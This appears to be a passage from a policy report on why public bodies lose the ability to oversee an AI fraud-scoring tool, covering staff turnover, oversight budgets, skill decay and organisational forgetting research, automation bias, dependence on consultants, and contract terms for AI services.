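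Rates for single departments are more useful here. The Institute for Government's *Moving on*, an older report, found that several UK departments, including the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, lost a quarter of their staff each year. Managers across Whitehall stayed in post for less than two years. If people leave at a steady rate, an average stay of two years means that d is about 40%. The institute also found that civil servants change jobs much faster in the UK than in other countries, where these rates may therefore be too high.

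| Share leaving each year | One trained person gone within 3 years | Within 5 years | All five gone within 3 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9% (UK civil service, 2026 figures) | 19% | 30% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 20% (example) | 49% | 67% | 3% | 14% |
| 25% (Treasury, Cabinet Office) | 58% | 76% | 6% | 26% |
| 40% (Whitehall managers) | 78% | 92% | 30% | 67% |

The last row matters because one named manager usually holds the power to switch off the fraud tool. By the third year, that manager has probably left the post, and the successor may never have heard of the shutdown procedure.

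The figures for five people are too optimistic, because colleagues often leave together. UK departments plan to cut their administration budgets by at least 11% in real terms by 2028-29, and the Institute for Government notes that the government is combining savings targets with schemes that pay staff to leave. In 2025-26, 450 people left the environment department and its agencies through such schemes, and 410 left the Cabinet Office and its agencies. Suppose the benefits office has a 5% chance each year of losing its whole oversight team to a cut or a reorganisation. Its chance of losing the team within three years is then 14%, compared with a 3% chance that all five people leave separately.

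The formula tracks individual people, but a function can survive a departure if the post still exists and the office hires and trains a successor. A permanent post remains when its holder leaves, whereas a post funded from the project budget ends on a date known in advance. Even permanent posts can go unfilled, as some have in the Pentagon's responsible AI office, and staff who stay can lose skills they seldom use.

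### What AI oversight costs each year

AI oversight has some running costs that a road or a payroll system does not. The budget below is invented and assumes that the benefits office paid 500,000 for its governance project.

| Item | What sets the cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | One full-time post | 80,000 |
| Storing logs | Number of claims and length of storage | 10,000 |
| Repeating tests | Four supplier updates a year, at 5,000 each | 20,000 |
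| Reviewers' hours | 20 random claims a month, an hour each, at 50 an hour | 12,000 |
| Outside audit | One a year | 40,000 |
| Training | New investigators | 8,000 |
| Total | | 170,000 |

These figures give an r of 0.34, so cumulative running costs exceed the price of the project in just under three years. The office does not fully control these costs. If the supplier updates the model every month instead of every quarter, the bill for tests rises from 20,000 to 60,000 and r rises to 0.42. An office that holds its budget steady will then have to leave two out of three updates untested.

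The audit is the easiest to postpone, since skipping it for a year has no visible effect. Skipping the random checks also saves money immediately, and the frauds they would have found remain unknown. The office is much less likely to cut the fraud tool itself, just as the Bolivian and Honduran water committees kept supplying water but stopped the tests.

### Whether AI tools will make the work cheap

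AI tools could soon do much of this work for far less money. They can read every log entry overnight, repeat the tests after each update, and draft the revised impact assessment. A tool that compared each month's list with the last could have flagged the blank rent fields within days. If such tools cut the cost of the analyst, the tests and the random checks by three-quarters, and the subscription costs 10,000 a year, the office's bill would fall from 170,000 to 96,000. The smaller sum would be easier to defend in a bad year, and a manager might even cover it without asking the finance department.

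The remaining work is harder to automate. An outside audit is valuable partly because someone independent is accountable for it, and US agencies still need an official to accept the risk. Someone also has to check the monitoring tool, because it is another AI system. If it learned from data collected after the form changed, it may treat blank rent fields as normal. Its subscription is also a running cost, so it can lapse in December along with the dashboard.

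Cheaper work could also make the staffing risk worse. An office that once needed five trained people may decide that one is enough, which at 20% turnover raises the three-year risk of having nobody left from 3% to 49%. If that person left, the tool would keep running tests, but its warnings would go to an unused mailbox. But its records might help any successor learn the job faster. If the office spent part of the 74,000 it saves on training a second person, the risk would fall to 24%.

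## How trained staff and organisations lose what they learned

The benefits office could keep its budget, its posts and all five of its trained people and still stop catching faults, because people forget skills they rarely use. The office can also lose knowledge when staff who understand a fault move on without sharing what they know. Psychologists have studied forgetting in individuals for more than a century, and economists have measured it in shipyards and aircraft plants, but none of that work involved AI. A few recent studies measure how people's judgment changes when they work with AI, but they cover months at most.

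### Skills that people stop using

The best-known summary of this research is a meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues (1998). It covered 53 articles on studies that tested people at the end of training and again after a period without practice. The table below gives its results, as reproduced in Tatel's *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023), with the loss in standard deviations. The last column shows where someone who was exactly average at the end of training would now rank among 100 newly trained people, with 1 as the worst, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution.

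| Time without practice | Number of results | Change in performance | Rank out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | +0.02 | 51 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 | 16 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 | 6 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 | 18 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 | 26 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 | 8 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 | 15 |
| More than a year | 3 | −1.27 | 10 |

Losses were generally larger after longer gaps, but the trend is very uneven, probably because each row mixes different tasks. Half the results come from gaps of a week or less, and only three come from gaps of more than a year, the period that matters most after a handover.

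Some of the tasks, such as memorising nonsense syllables, were also very unlike office work. Wang's *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (2010) covered only training relevant to workplaces and found a smaller average loss of 0.38, which would put the average trainee at about 35 out of 100. For gaps of more than a day, the loss ranged from 0.24 to 0.84 and had no clear linear relationship to the length of the gap. According to Tatel, none of Wang's results came from gaps longer than 180 days.

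The evidence on long gaps without practice is better for physical skills. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the published version of Tatel's analysis, pooled 457 reports on skills that involve movement. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, and people lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months without use. They lost half of their gain in speed after 13 months. Doubting a fraud score is not a physical skill, so these figures don't forecast how long an investigator's training will last, but they suggest that relying on a single course in the last month of a project is risky.

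Choosing quick learners may not reduce forgetting. In *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, a laboratory study, people spent four to eight hours learning two tasks, one of which was assembling and taking apart a mechanical device. They came back up to 114 days later. The amount they had learned and the time since then explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, and their speed of learning made no difference.

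People usually relearn a forgotten skill faster than they first learned it. Tatel describes early researchers who found this by experimenting on themselves. One of them, Swift, spent 50 days teaching himself to type, stopped for more than two years, and then retrained for 11 days. An analyst whose skills have faded may therefore need only a short refresher, but someone has to notice the decline first.

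### Which kind of task oversight is

Arthur and colleagues found that skill at mental tasks faded more than skill at physical ones, with average losses of 1.15 and 0.75. The gap was wider between tasks scored on accuracy, with a loss of 1.02, and tasks scored on speed, with a loss of 0.33. Most oversight belongs to the group with the larger loss in both comparisons. An investigator who doubts a high score, for example, is doing mental work that is judged by whether the doubt is correct.

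The complexity of the office's work may partly protect its staff's skills. Wang found that people lost about half as much skill on tasks with many distinct steps as on simple ones (0.26 against 0.50), and a third as much on tasks whose conditions kept changing as on stable ones (0.20 against 0.61). Tracing a fault to the claim form has many steps, and each fault is different. But people lost more skill on tasks that demanded more coordination and careful timing than on those that demanded little.

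How often staff practise probably matters more than any of this. The benefits office practises monitoring far more often than intervention. Its analyst reads the dashboard every month, but its manager may go five years without switching off the fraud tool. Similarly, a doctor who learned to insert a breathing tube during training may see only two patients who need one over the next five years. Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after certifying in it.

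A manager who has forgotten how to stop the tool can read the procedure, if it is up to date and easy to find. But a manual won't help an analyst who no longer finds a sudden run of private tenants suspicious, because the analyst has no reason to open it.

### A model of organisational forgetting

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) studied the American shipyards that built cargo vessels, known as Liberty ships, during the Second World War. The yards needed far less labour per ship as they gained experience. Economists had usually measured experience by counting every ship a yard had ever built, which implies that a yard never forgets. Argote and colleagues allowed experience to fade:

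K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

Here K(t) is the stock of knowledge in month t, q(t) is the new practice that month (the ships built), and λ is the share of the previous month's stock that the yard keeps. If λ is 1, the yard loses no knowledge and K is the total number of ships built so far. If λ is below 1, old practice counts for less than recent practice. The monthly loss, 1 − λ, is the rate of knowledge depreciation.

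*The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post that quotes a book by Hidalgo, gives their estimate as a loss of 15% to 25% a month, so λ is between 0.75 and 0.85. If a yard stops building, q is zero and the stock shrinks in a year to λ¹² of its original size, which is 3% if λ is 0.75 and 14% if λ is 0.85. The table extends the calculation to two and five years and adds two later estimates, explained in the next part of this section.

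| Estimate | λ | Left after 1 year without practice | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipyards, Argote and colleagues, fastest loss | 0.75 | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Shipyards, Argote and colleagues, slowest loss | 0.85 | 14% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| Shipyards, later estimate, fastest loss | 0.94 | 48% | 23% | 2% |
| Aircraft | 0.96 | 61% | 38% | 9% |
| Shipyards, later estimate, slowest loss | 0.97 | 69% | 48% | 16% |
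| No forgetting | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If an organisation keeps practising, its stock, K, settles where the monthly loss, (1 − λ)K, equals the month's new practice, q, so K = q/(1 − λ). At a λ of 0.75, the organisation retains the equivalent of four months' practice, however many years it has been working. At 0.96, it retains 25 months' worth.

Suppose the consultants give the benefits office's staff 20 practice faults a month for nine months, and the staff then meet two real faults a month. If λ, the share of experience retained from one month to the next, is 0.75, their stock of experience is 74 when the project closes and 10 a year later, a fall of 86%. If λ is 0.96, the stock falls from 154 to 114, or by 26%. The office would need to retrain its staff almost at once in the first case, but could probably wait in the second. Nobody has measured λ for AI oversight, so the office cannot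 know which case it resembles.

### Why later studies found slower forgetting

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-examined the same shipyards using records from the US National Archives. The records were detailed enough to account for changes in what the yards were building and to test other forms of the learning curve. Thompson found much slower forgetting than earlier studies had, and concluded that the true rate "may well be zero". *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* puts Thompson's estimate at 3% to 6% a month and adds that a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is true at 6%, but at 3% the yard would still have 69% of its knowledge after a year.

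A yard that switches to an unfamiliar ship needs more labour even if its workers remember everything, and a model that ignores the switch will count that extra labour as forgetting. Benkard met the same problem in *Learning and Forgetting*, which uses data on the Lockheed L-1011 airliner. Lockheed built 250 of these planes between 1970 and 1984. The labour needed per plane fell to about a sixth of its starting level by the 112th plane and then rose again. Part of the rise came when Lockheed introduced a shorter version, for which only about 70% of existing experience was useful. Once Benkard allowed for that, the estimated rate of forgetting dropped, and λ came out at 0.96.

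A loss of 39% a year is still large, and Benkard offers two explanations. Workers repeated some tasks only rarely, and Lockheed's union contract made any change in staffing more disruptive. Senior workers could claim better jobs as they opened up and take junior workers' jobs during layoffs, so a single opening could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar work. The loss of knowledge also hurt output less than the 39% suggests. In Benkard's model, labour per plane varies with experience to the power of −0.63, so a plant left with 61% of its experience would need about 36% more labour per plane.

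Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012) dispute even this. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked as economists at McDonnell Douglas, one of Lockheed's competitors, and knew what happened on an assembly line when orders picked up. According to Clement's *Is forgetting a problem?* (2011), their model included parts shortages, strikes, and airlines' demands for spare parts from unfinished planes. It closely tracked the costs of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 without including organisational forgetting. For the L-1011 they had to use a substitute measure of parts shortages, and again found that forgetting mattered much less than Benkard had thought.

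They also looked at strikes, when the regular workers got no practice at all. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. Supervisors and managers ran the production line during the strikes, so the organisation kept practising. The benefits office is in nearly the opposite position after a handover, because its regular staff stay and the people who knew most about the oversight leave. The strikes are therefore weak evidence that the office would recover as quickly.

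The lower estimates are more convincing than the original one because the later researchers checked for other causes and found that these explained most of the apparent forgetting. For planning, a monthly loss of 3% to 6% seems a more sensible guess than 25%. Even at those rates, an office that stopped practising altogether would retain between 2% and 16% of what it had learned after five years.

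Most of these studies count hours of labour. *"Organizational Forgetting" and Supply Chains*, by Cottrill Research, describes a study of quality, which is closer to the purpose of oversight. The researchers analysed more than 2,700 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer and found that forgetting affected 16% of the quality gains that suppliers had made simply by doing the work.

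These figures don't separate what staff forget from what is lost when they leave. David and Brachet, in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, measured the two effects separately in ambulance companies, where results can be traced to individual paramedics. Staff turnover contributed twice as much to the companies' forgetting as the decline in individual skill. If that ratio held in the benefits office, refresher courses for the remaining staff would address only about a third of the loss.

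### What written records save

Written records work well for preserving facts when staff leave, such as past fraud counts, the date of a change to the claim form, the fraud tool's settings before an update, and the steps for switching the tool off. Records do not deteriorate through disuse, but they can go missing, as they did at the US Small Business Administration.

The reasons for a policy are harder to preserve than the policy itself. Suppose the consultants had the office check 20 random claims a month because an earlier trial with five had missed a serious fault. The archived policy gives the number but not the reason for it. Three years later, a manager who needs to save money cuts the number to five, not knowing that five had already proved too few.

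Corbett, Grube and colleagues (2018), in *Singular memory or institutional memories?*, argue that researchers have too often treated a government's memory as a store of files. They say much of it is held by people, some outside the department, who retell what happened and revise the story as they go. On this view, those who hold the office's memory of the rent fault include the analyst who found it, the supplier's engineer who fixed it and perhaps a tenants' charity that complained. If all three move on, the office still has the file, but nobody knows to look for it.

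There is some evidence that such losses harm government projects. According to *Organizational Memory Loss*, a blog post, a 2025 article in the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* examined federal IT projects across 94 US agencies and found that staff turnover significantly disrupted results. This happened even though the agencies presumably had plenty of documents.

AI makes it easier to search old files, and a successor could now ask an assistant for every past incident that involved a blank field. But it also makes documents less reliable as evidence that anyone understands them. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, points out that institutions have long accepted case notes as proof of professional judgment, which is no longer safe when AI can write them. In the benefits office, the analyst once had to think through each monthly review. AI could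 now write fluent reviews that make the archive look better than ever without anyone thinking them through.

### Reviewers who rarely see a fault

Even an analyst who remembers the training may overlook a fault after months of seeing none. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for a tool among other objects in cluttered images, a task similar to airport luggage screening. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of them. When only one image in a hundred did, they missed 30%. They had become quicker to decide that nothing was there, although the tools were no harder to see.

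The benefits office checks 20 random claims a month, or 240 a year. If 1% of them contain a visible fault, the reviewer will come across one about every five months and, at the miss rate in the experiment, catch one about every seven months. Reviewing claims takes longer than glancing at images, so the real miss rate could be quite different, but long stretches without a fault are likely either way.

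A better tool makes those stretches longer. In the forgetting model, the stock of knowledge settles at q/(1 − λ), which is proportional to the amount of practice. If an improved tool makes one fault every two months instead of two a month, the staff's stock eventually falls by three-quarters, whatever the value of λ. The public may still be better off, since staff who miss 30% of six faults a year let 1.8 through, while staff who miss 10% of 24 let 2.4 through. The trouble comes when a change outside the tool, such as the office's redesign of its claim form, suddenly makes faults common again after staff have had years to lose the habit of looking for them.

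Automation bias, or trusting the machine too readily, adds to this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. Doctors who received only sound advice scored 85% on average, while those who received some deliberately wrong advice scored 73%.

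The trial involved AI, but it tested each doctor only once, so it did not measure decay. The doctors' training was longer than the course most investigators would get from a nine-month governance project, yet it did not fully protect them.

Gaube and colleagues add that overseers can introduce errors and biases of their own. An investigator anxious to look alert may override correct scores. The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of whether staff are still paying attention, unless someone also checks how many were correct.

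### Losing the skill needed to judge the tool

Staff who rely on a tool may gradually lose the ability to do the work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors perform without AI once they are used to it.

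Researchers studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI for colonoscopies at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, doctors worked with or without AI depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

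Before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they began using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. If skill loss was the cause, the doctors lost about a fifth of their detection rate within three months, even though they were still doing nearly half of their examinations without AI.

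That is very uncertain, because the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without exposure to AI. Anything else that changed over the winter could have contributed. The workload, for example, rose from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas. The patients may also have differed in ways that the researchers' statistical adjustments did not capture.

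The results with AI are another reason for caution. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, even though AI was supposed to raise detection. Either AI helped little in these centres, or something other than lost skill was lowering detection for everyone. If the second explanation is right, the true effect of relying on AI is smaller than 6 points and could be close to zero.

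Even if the effect is real, the study doesn't show whether doctors lost skill or changed their habits. A doctor who is used to seeing a marker on the screen may search less carefully when it is missing. That habit might disappear within days of switching the AI off, whereas a lost skill would require retraining. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline levels off or continues. A longer comparison that kept some doctors away from AI altogether would settle much of this.

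The study gives a public body reason to measure how well its own staff perform unaided, but it is not yet enough to forecast how far that performance will fall. It also covers only people who were already skilled. An investigator who joins the benefits office in its third year of using the fraud tool may never have picked claims without a ranked list, and so may have no earlier skill to lose.

Some of these losses do no harm. Yao, who makes a conceptual argument without data, notes that a doctor who no longer calculates risk scores by hand can still practise good medicine if they can tell when a number is implausible. By the same reasoning, the benefits office doesn't need investigators who can score 10,000 claims a month themselves. Yao worries that each time people successfully delegate a task to AI, they can lose another chance to practise the judgment they need to supervise the AI.

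In the benefits office, that judgment includes knowing how to work without the tool. If the manager switches it off, the investigators have to choose 300 of 10,000 claims by hand until the supplier fixes the fault. In the first year, most of them remember how they used to do this. By the fifth year perhaps nobody does, and a manager who suspects a fault then has to either keep using a tool that may be wrong or rely on investigators who no longer know how to choose claims themselves.

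## Dependence on the contractor for knowledge, code and access

If consultants did most of the oversight themselves, the benefits office's staff may never have learned how to do it. The consultants take their knowledge with them when they leave in the ninth month, and they may take the code and passwords too. The office could then have a full budget and capable staff and still need to call the contractor to find out what its fraud tool is doing.

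### How output can rise while ability does not

Suppose the contract requires impact assessments for six AI systems. In capacity substitution, the consultant writes them alone, taking five days for each, or 30 in all. In capacity building, the office's analyst writes them, and the consultant spends ten days coaching the analyst through each of the first three and two days checking each of the others, or 36 in all. Either way, the office gets six assessments and the closing report lists them as complete, but only capacity building also gives the office someone who can write the seventh.

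An office can become dependent on a contractor without anyone intending it. If coaching the analyst takes six extra days at 1,000 a day, a firm paid a fixed sum for six accepted assessments gives up 6,000. Deadlines also discourage coaching, because coached assessments take longer at first. A manager with six assessments due in April will probably ask the consultants to write them and plan to train the analyst later, when the contract has nearly run out. Paying by the day removes the firm's loss from coaching, but then the firm earns more the longer the office needs it.

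*An Old Challenge in the New Era* (Hoskins, 2025) describes how Britain's National Health Service (NHS) tied payment strictly to deliverables in its IT programme. The NHS gave each region's work to one contractor and paid only when the contractor met fixed milestones. Contractors feared penalties, so they avoided admitting errors and did only what the contract literally required. Hoskins counts this among several causes of the programme's failure. A contractor in that position has little reason to spend a week explaining a fault to the client's staff.

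*Lessons learned* (2025), from the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, recommends that contracts specify which skills civil servants should gain and how the consultants will teach them. It recommends teaching these skills throughout the project rather than handing over documents at the end. Such a clause makes teaching a contractual obligation, but the public body still has to check that its staff can do the work, because the firm could otherwise satisfy the clause with a workshop and an attendance list.

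### What helps knowledge pass to the client

The most relevant research covers enterprise resource planning software, which organisations use for tasks such as accounting and purchasing. Firms usually hire consultants to help install it and expect their own employees to learn enough to maintain it afterwards. Researchers surveyed matched pairs of consultants and clients from 96 of these projects. Their measure of knowledge transfer included whether clients applied what they had learned, a harder test than whether they finished a course. Knowledge, motivation and communication factors all influenced the transfer, and the data supported nine of the researchers' 13 predictions.

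Motivation could be the weak point in the benefits office, because an analyst whose contract ends in December has little reason to master a dashboard in September.

Hiring famous experts may not do much for knowledge transfer. *Consultant competence trust doesn't pay off, but benevolent trust does!* reports a survey of 80 matched pairs from similar projects, in which clients' trust in the consultants' goodwill helped knowledge transfer but trust in their expertise did not. One possible reason is that people ask more basic questions of someone they believe is on their side.

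Gable, Broadbent and colleagues argue in *The IT Consulting Process Through a Knowledge Management Lens* that knowledge transfer depends on how well clients understand the work and how involved they are in it. When a manager hires consultants because staff have no time for oversight, the staff also have no time to learn how to do it.

These surveys can show which conditions accompany learning, but not whether those conditions cause it. The people surveyed also had an advantage over people who oversee AI, because those who maintain an accounting system use it constantly. An analyst overseeing an AI system may learn just as much from the consultants but then go five months without seeing a fault.

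### The sudden test of 2025

Contractors usually leave on a date known in advance. But in early 2025 the US government cut 83% of USAID's programmes, and outside teams in many countries stopped work within weeks. The cuts showed who controlled the servers and paid the staff.

DHIS2's *Now is the time to invest in locally-owned health data systems* (2025) reports that DATIM, the global database of PEPFAR, the US programme against HIV, effectively went offline overnight, and that local staff who had collected and analysed data for USAID programmes lost their jobs or went on unpaid leave. Kenya's health ministry suddenly lost access to the national electronic medical records system that March. Powell and Badiee's *A Year After USAID* (2026) reports that Zambia also temporarily lost access to critical health data systems, and that Ethiopia's livestock information and animal-disease monitoring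 stopped for a time.

Karim (2026) argues in *The aid collapse is a stress test for locally built health tech* that poorer countries "rented" most of their digital health systems and never really owned them. Karim co-founded a health platform in Bangladesh, so he has a commercial interest in local alternatives, but DATIM fits his description well.

Other systems seem to have held up better. DHIS2 is a free, open-source platform that health ministries in more than 90 countries use to collect figures from clinics. Its developers at the University of Oslo surveyed the local groups that support it and reported that every national DHIS2 system was still online. But data collection for some programmes, such as tuberculosis, stopped where US projects had paid the local staff. Some core technical teams also had to stop work because US agencies had funded them entirely.

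This is weak evidence. The survey was informal, the article doesn't say how many people replied, and the respondents help run the systems they described. The article also includes an appeal for investment in DHIS2. It appeared about two months after the cuts began, too early to show whether a ministry could keep a system going for a year.

Independent evidence is scarce. The Health Data Collaborative, an international partnership, collected 79 survey responses from 37 countries in February 2025. Only a third of the systems covered were fully operational, and about 70% had disruptions to data management and reporting. But 90% of the respondents were non-governmental bodies, so the survey is weak evidence about systems that ministries ran themselves. Powell and Badiee, writing a year later, confirm some of the losses but do not report how many national DHIS2 systems kept running, so the survival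 of these systems remains plausible but unconfirmed.

Kenya is a useful comparison because it also runs a national DHIS2 system. If the developers' survey is right, the same ministry kept one system and lost another within the same few weeks, so national wealth or general competence can't explain the difference. Control of the system may explain it, but so may cost, because patient records take more money and staff to maintain than monthly totals from clinics.

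Being online is also a low standard for a system to meet. The Bolivian and Honduran water committees kept supplying water after they stopped testing it, and a health database can likewise keep accepting figures every month after the people who checked them have left.

The same thing could happen to the benefits office on a small scale. If the consultants host the dashboard in their own cloud account, it can disappear on the day the contract ends, even though the analyst still knows how to read it. If two years of fraud counts were stored only in that account, the office could not recreate them. Losing the dashboard's code would matter less than it once did, since an analyst with an AI coding tool could probably rebuild something simple in a few days.

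### Whether consultancy leads to more consultancy

Richer governments rarely lose all their contractors at once. The more gradual danger is that an office that never learns a task must keep paying others to do it. *The London Big Con* (2025), a report by the think tank Autonomy, draws on Mazzucato and Collington's 2023 book *The Big Con* for the argument that dependence on consultants weakens the state and puts its institutional memory at risk.

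The best data on this dependence come from English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run NHS hospitals, because each publishes what it spends on consultants. *The management consultancy effect* (2021), by Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, used four years of data from 120 trusts. Trusts that had spent heavily on consultants in the past tended to spend heavily later, although their efficiency had not improved. According to PolicyBristol's *A consultancy habit?*, a briefing by three of the researchers, greater use of consultants was associated with 3.5% to 8% lower efficiency, depending on the measure. A minority of trusts improved.

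The researchers conclude that using consultants increases demand for more consultancy. Trusts can also spend repeatedly on consultants because their needs last for years. A trust with a ten-year building programme will hire consultants in most of those years whether or not they create extra demand.

The link with inefficiency is also hard to interpret. *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency* (Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, 2019) examined up to 128 trusts a year from 2009-10 to 2012-13, which each spent an average of £1.2 million a year on consultants. Its main measure was an index on which 100 is the national average cost of treating a given mix of patients and 110 is 10% above that average. Each extra £100,000 spent on consultancy was associated with a rise of about 0.1 points.

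Kirkpatrick and colleagues also estimate that a trust's total costs rose by £880 for every £100,000 spent on consultants. This does not fit with the index, because the average trust spent about £325 million a year, and 0.1% of that is £325,000. The £880 comes from a measure of spending per bed, so it may be the increase for each bed, which would total £660,000 in a trust with 750 beds. If costs rose by three to six times the consultants' fees, bad advice is unlikely to be the only reason. Some trusts may have hired consultants because they were already going through something expensive, such as a reorganisation.

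In its reply to Sturdy and Kirkpatrick's *Management consultants in healthcare do more harm than good*, the UK trade body for consultancies similarly objects that trusts in financial trouble are more likely to seek outside advice. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested for this in 2019 and found that efficiency had no significant effect on later spending on consultants. However, several of the models in their 2023 study show less efficient trusts spending more on consultants. The hospital data therefore give little reason to expect efficiency gains from consultancy, but do not establish that it causes harm.

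That 2023 study, *Beyond hollowing out* by Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, is also the best evidence against the idea that consultants empty out the state. It followed about 125 trusts a year for six years and found that spending on consultants did not lead to fewer managers. Trusts with more managers spent more on consultants, but trusts spent less if a larger share of their managers did planning and change work similar to what consultants offer. That share averaged 16%, and the estimates imply that a trust at 21% would spend about a fifth less than an average one.

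This is good evidence that consultants did not take managers' jobs. It does not rule out capacity substitution, because the researchers counted managers but did not test what they could do. A trust could keep every manager and still have nobody able to repeat the consultants' analysis. The result about in-house planners is more useful for the benefits office. It suggests, though only by analogy, that hiring a permanent analyst might partly pay for itself by reducing the need for consultants.

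Governments often can't tell whether they are repeatedly paying for the same skill. The National Audit Office found four estimates of what UK central government spent on consultants in 2022-23, from £1.34 billion to £2.23 billion. Inconsistent records also stop departments seeing which gaps they repeatedly hire consultants to fill. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee has warned that large contracts mixing consultancy with other services may let departments reclassify their spending, according to Wired-Gov.

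The UK government once tried to retain what it learned. In 2021 it set up the Government Consulting Hub, an in-house consultancy of 70 to 100 people. That December the hub launched a platform for sharing consultants' methods and materials across departments. The Cabinet Office closed the hub in January 2023 to reduce staff numbers, and the platform ended with it.

### When hiring consultants makes sense

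Some skills are too specialised to justify a full-time post. Suppose the benefits office needs an expert in hidden bias for ten days a year. At 1,000 a day, a consultant costs 10,000, compared with 80,000 for a full-time employee. The consultant may also be better at the job, because they test AI systems all year, while an employee who does it for two weeks may get out of practice. Departments told the National Audit Office that pay limits and hiring restrictions make skilled staff hard to recruit.

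Consultants can also start quickly, which matters when an office discovers a serious fault and cannot wait months for a new recruit. They bring an outside view, which helps if staff are afraid to tell the director that an expensive tool does not work. But a firm that hopes for another contract also has a reason to hold back criticism. PolicyBristol warns that consultants rarely challenge "the hand that feeds them".

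Clients are generally satisfied. In the National Audit Office's survey, 86% of 48 respondents called consultants' contribution valuable, and 40% called it extremely valuable. The respondents worked in commercial teams or were responsible for hiring consultants, so many were probably judging their own purchases. The trade body claims a return of £6 for every £1 in fees, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues link to clients' assessments.

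Dependence on the contractor does the least damage where the office can wait for help and choose among several firms. Both are true of a yearly bias test, but monthly monitoring can't wait, because a fault like the blank rent field keeps harming tenants until someone notices it.

### AI bought as a service

The consultants leave after nine months, but the company that supplies the fraud tool stays. If the office buys AI as a service, the tool runs on the supplier's computers, and the office sends in claims and receives scores. Unless the contract provides otherwise, the supplier may hold the model and the logs and decide whether anyone else can test them.

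This arrangement is now common in the US government. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), from the office that audits federal spending for Congress, examined 13 purchases at four agencies, covering 44 contracts and agreements. Most of the contracts were for services. Officials at all the agencies GAO interviewed said they had trouble securing data rights and finding ways to test the systems. The cases show how these problems arise but not how often, because the sample was not representative.

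Two examples come from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). One tool assessed building damage from aerial images, but FEMA could not share the results with other federal and state bodies because it had not obtained certain data rights when it awarded the contract. FEMA also wanted an AI tool to help communities write disaster plans, and it used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. This limited the terms it could add, so it could not require the supplier to test the tool after the award.

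Maven, a military programme that uses AI to pick out possible targets in images, had a similar problem. Its early contracts lacked clear requirements, so officials could not hold suppliers to account for what they delivered. Officials added performance measures to later contracts.

Public bodies sometimes acquire AI without negotiating any terms for it because they didn't set out to buy it. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, bought software to track maintenance and found that the supplier had included a chatbot. A public body may need to oversee a system that its contract barely mentions.

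A public body can also give its supplier knowledge that it doesn't record for itself. FEMA staff told the supplier of the damage tool that its model struggled to distinguish between types of dwelling. They didn't document this, so other FEMA staff using the same contract might not have learned of it. FEMA renewed the contract for a year but had retired the tool by February 2026.

Hoskins's remedy is for the public body to be an "intelligent customer", with enough in-house technical skill to run independent tests and challenge suppliers' claims. Without that skill, a supplier can exaggerate a tool's benefits or play down its faults to avoid paying for repairs. Suppliers can also make it expensive to leave, for example by storing data in a format that other systems cannot read. Splitting a large purchase into smaller contracts makes each supplier easier to replace, but the public body then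 needs more skill to coordinate them.

### Terms that let an office check for itself

The table applies this to the broken rent field.

| Contract term | What the office can do | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to logs and input data in a readable format | See that the rent field is blank for every private tenant | The office must ask the supplier whether anything is wrong |
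| The right to run its own tests at any time | Send the same claim with and without the rent figure and compare the scores | The office must take the supplier's word for the cause |
| Numerical standards for performance | Show that the tool has breached the contract and demand a repair | The supplier can reply that the tool works as designed |
| The right to share outputs and test results | Ask an auditor or another agency for a second opinion | The office needs the supplier's permission |
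| Export of data and settings when the contract ends | Move to another tool and keep its past records | Leaving means starting again |

Whether the office can find the fault without the supplier's help depends on its access to logs and its right to test. The other contract terms affect what it can do once it has found the fault. The office can show that a blank rent field raises the score by testing two claims that differ only in that field, without access to the model itself. Such tests can still miss a fault that nobody has thought to look for.

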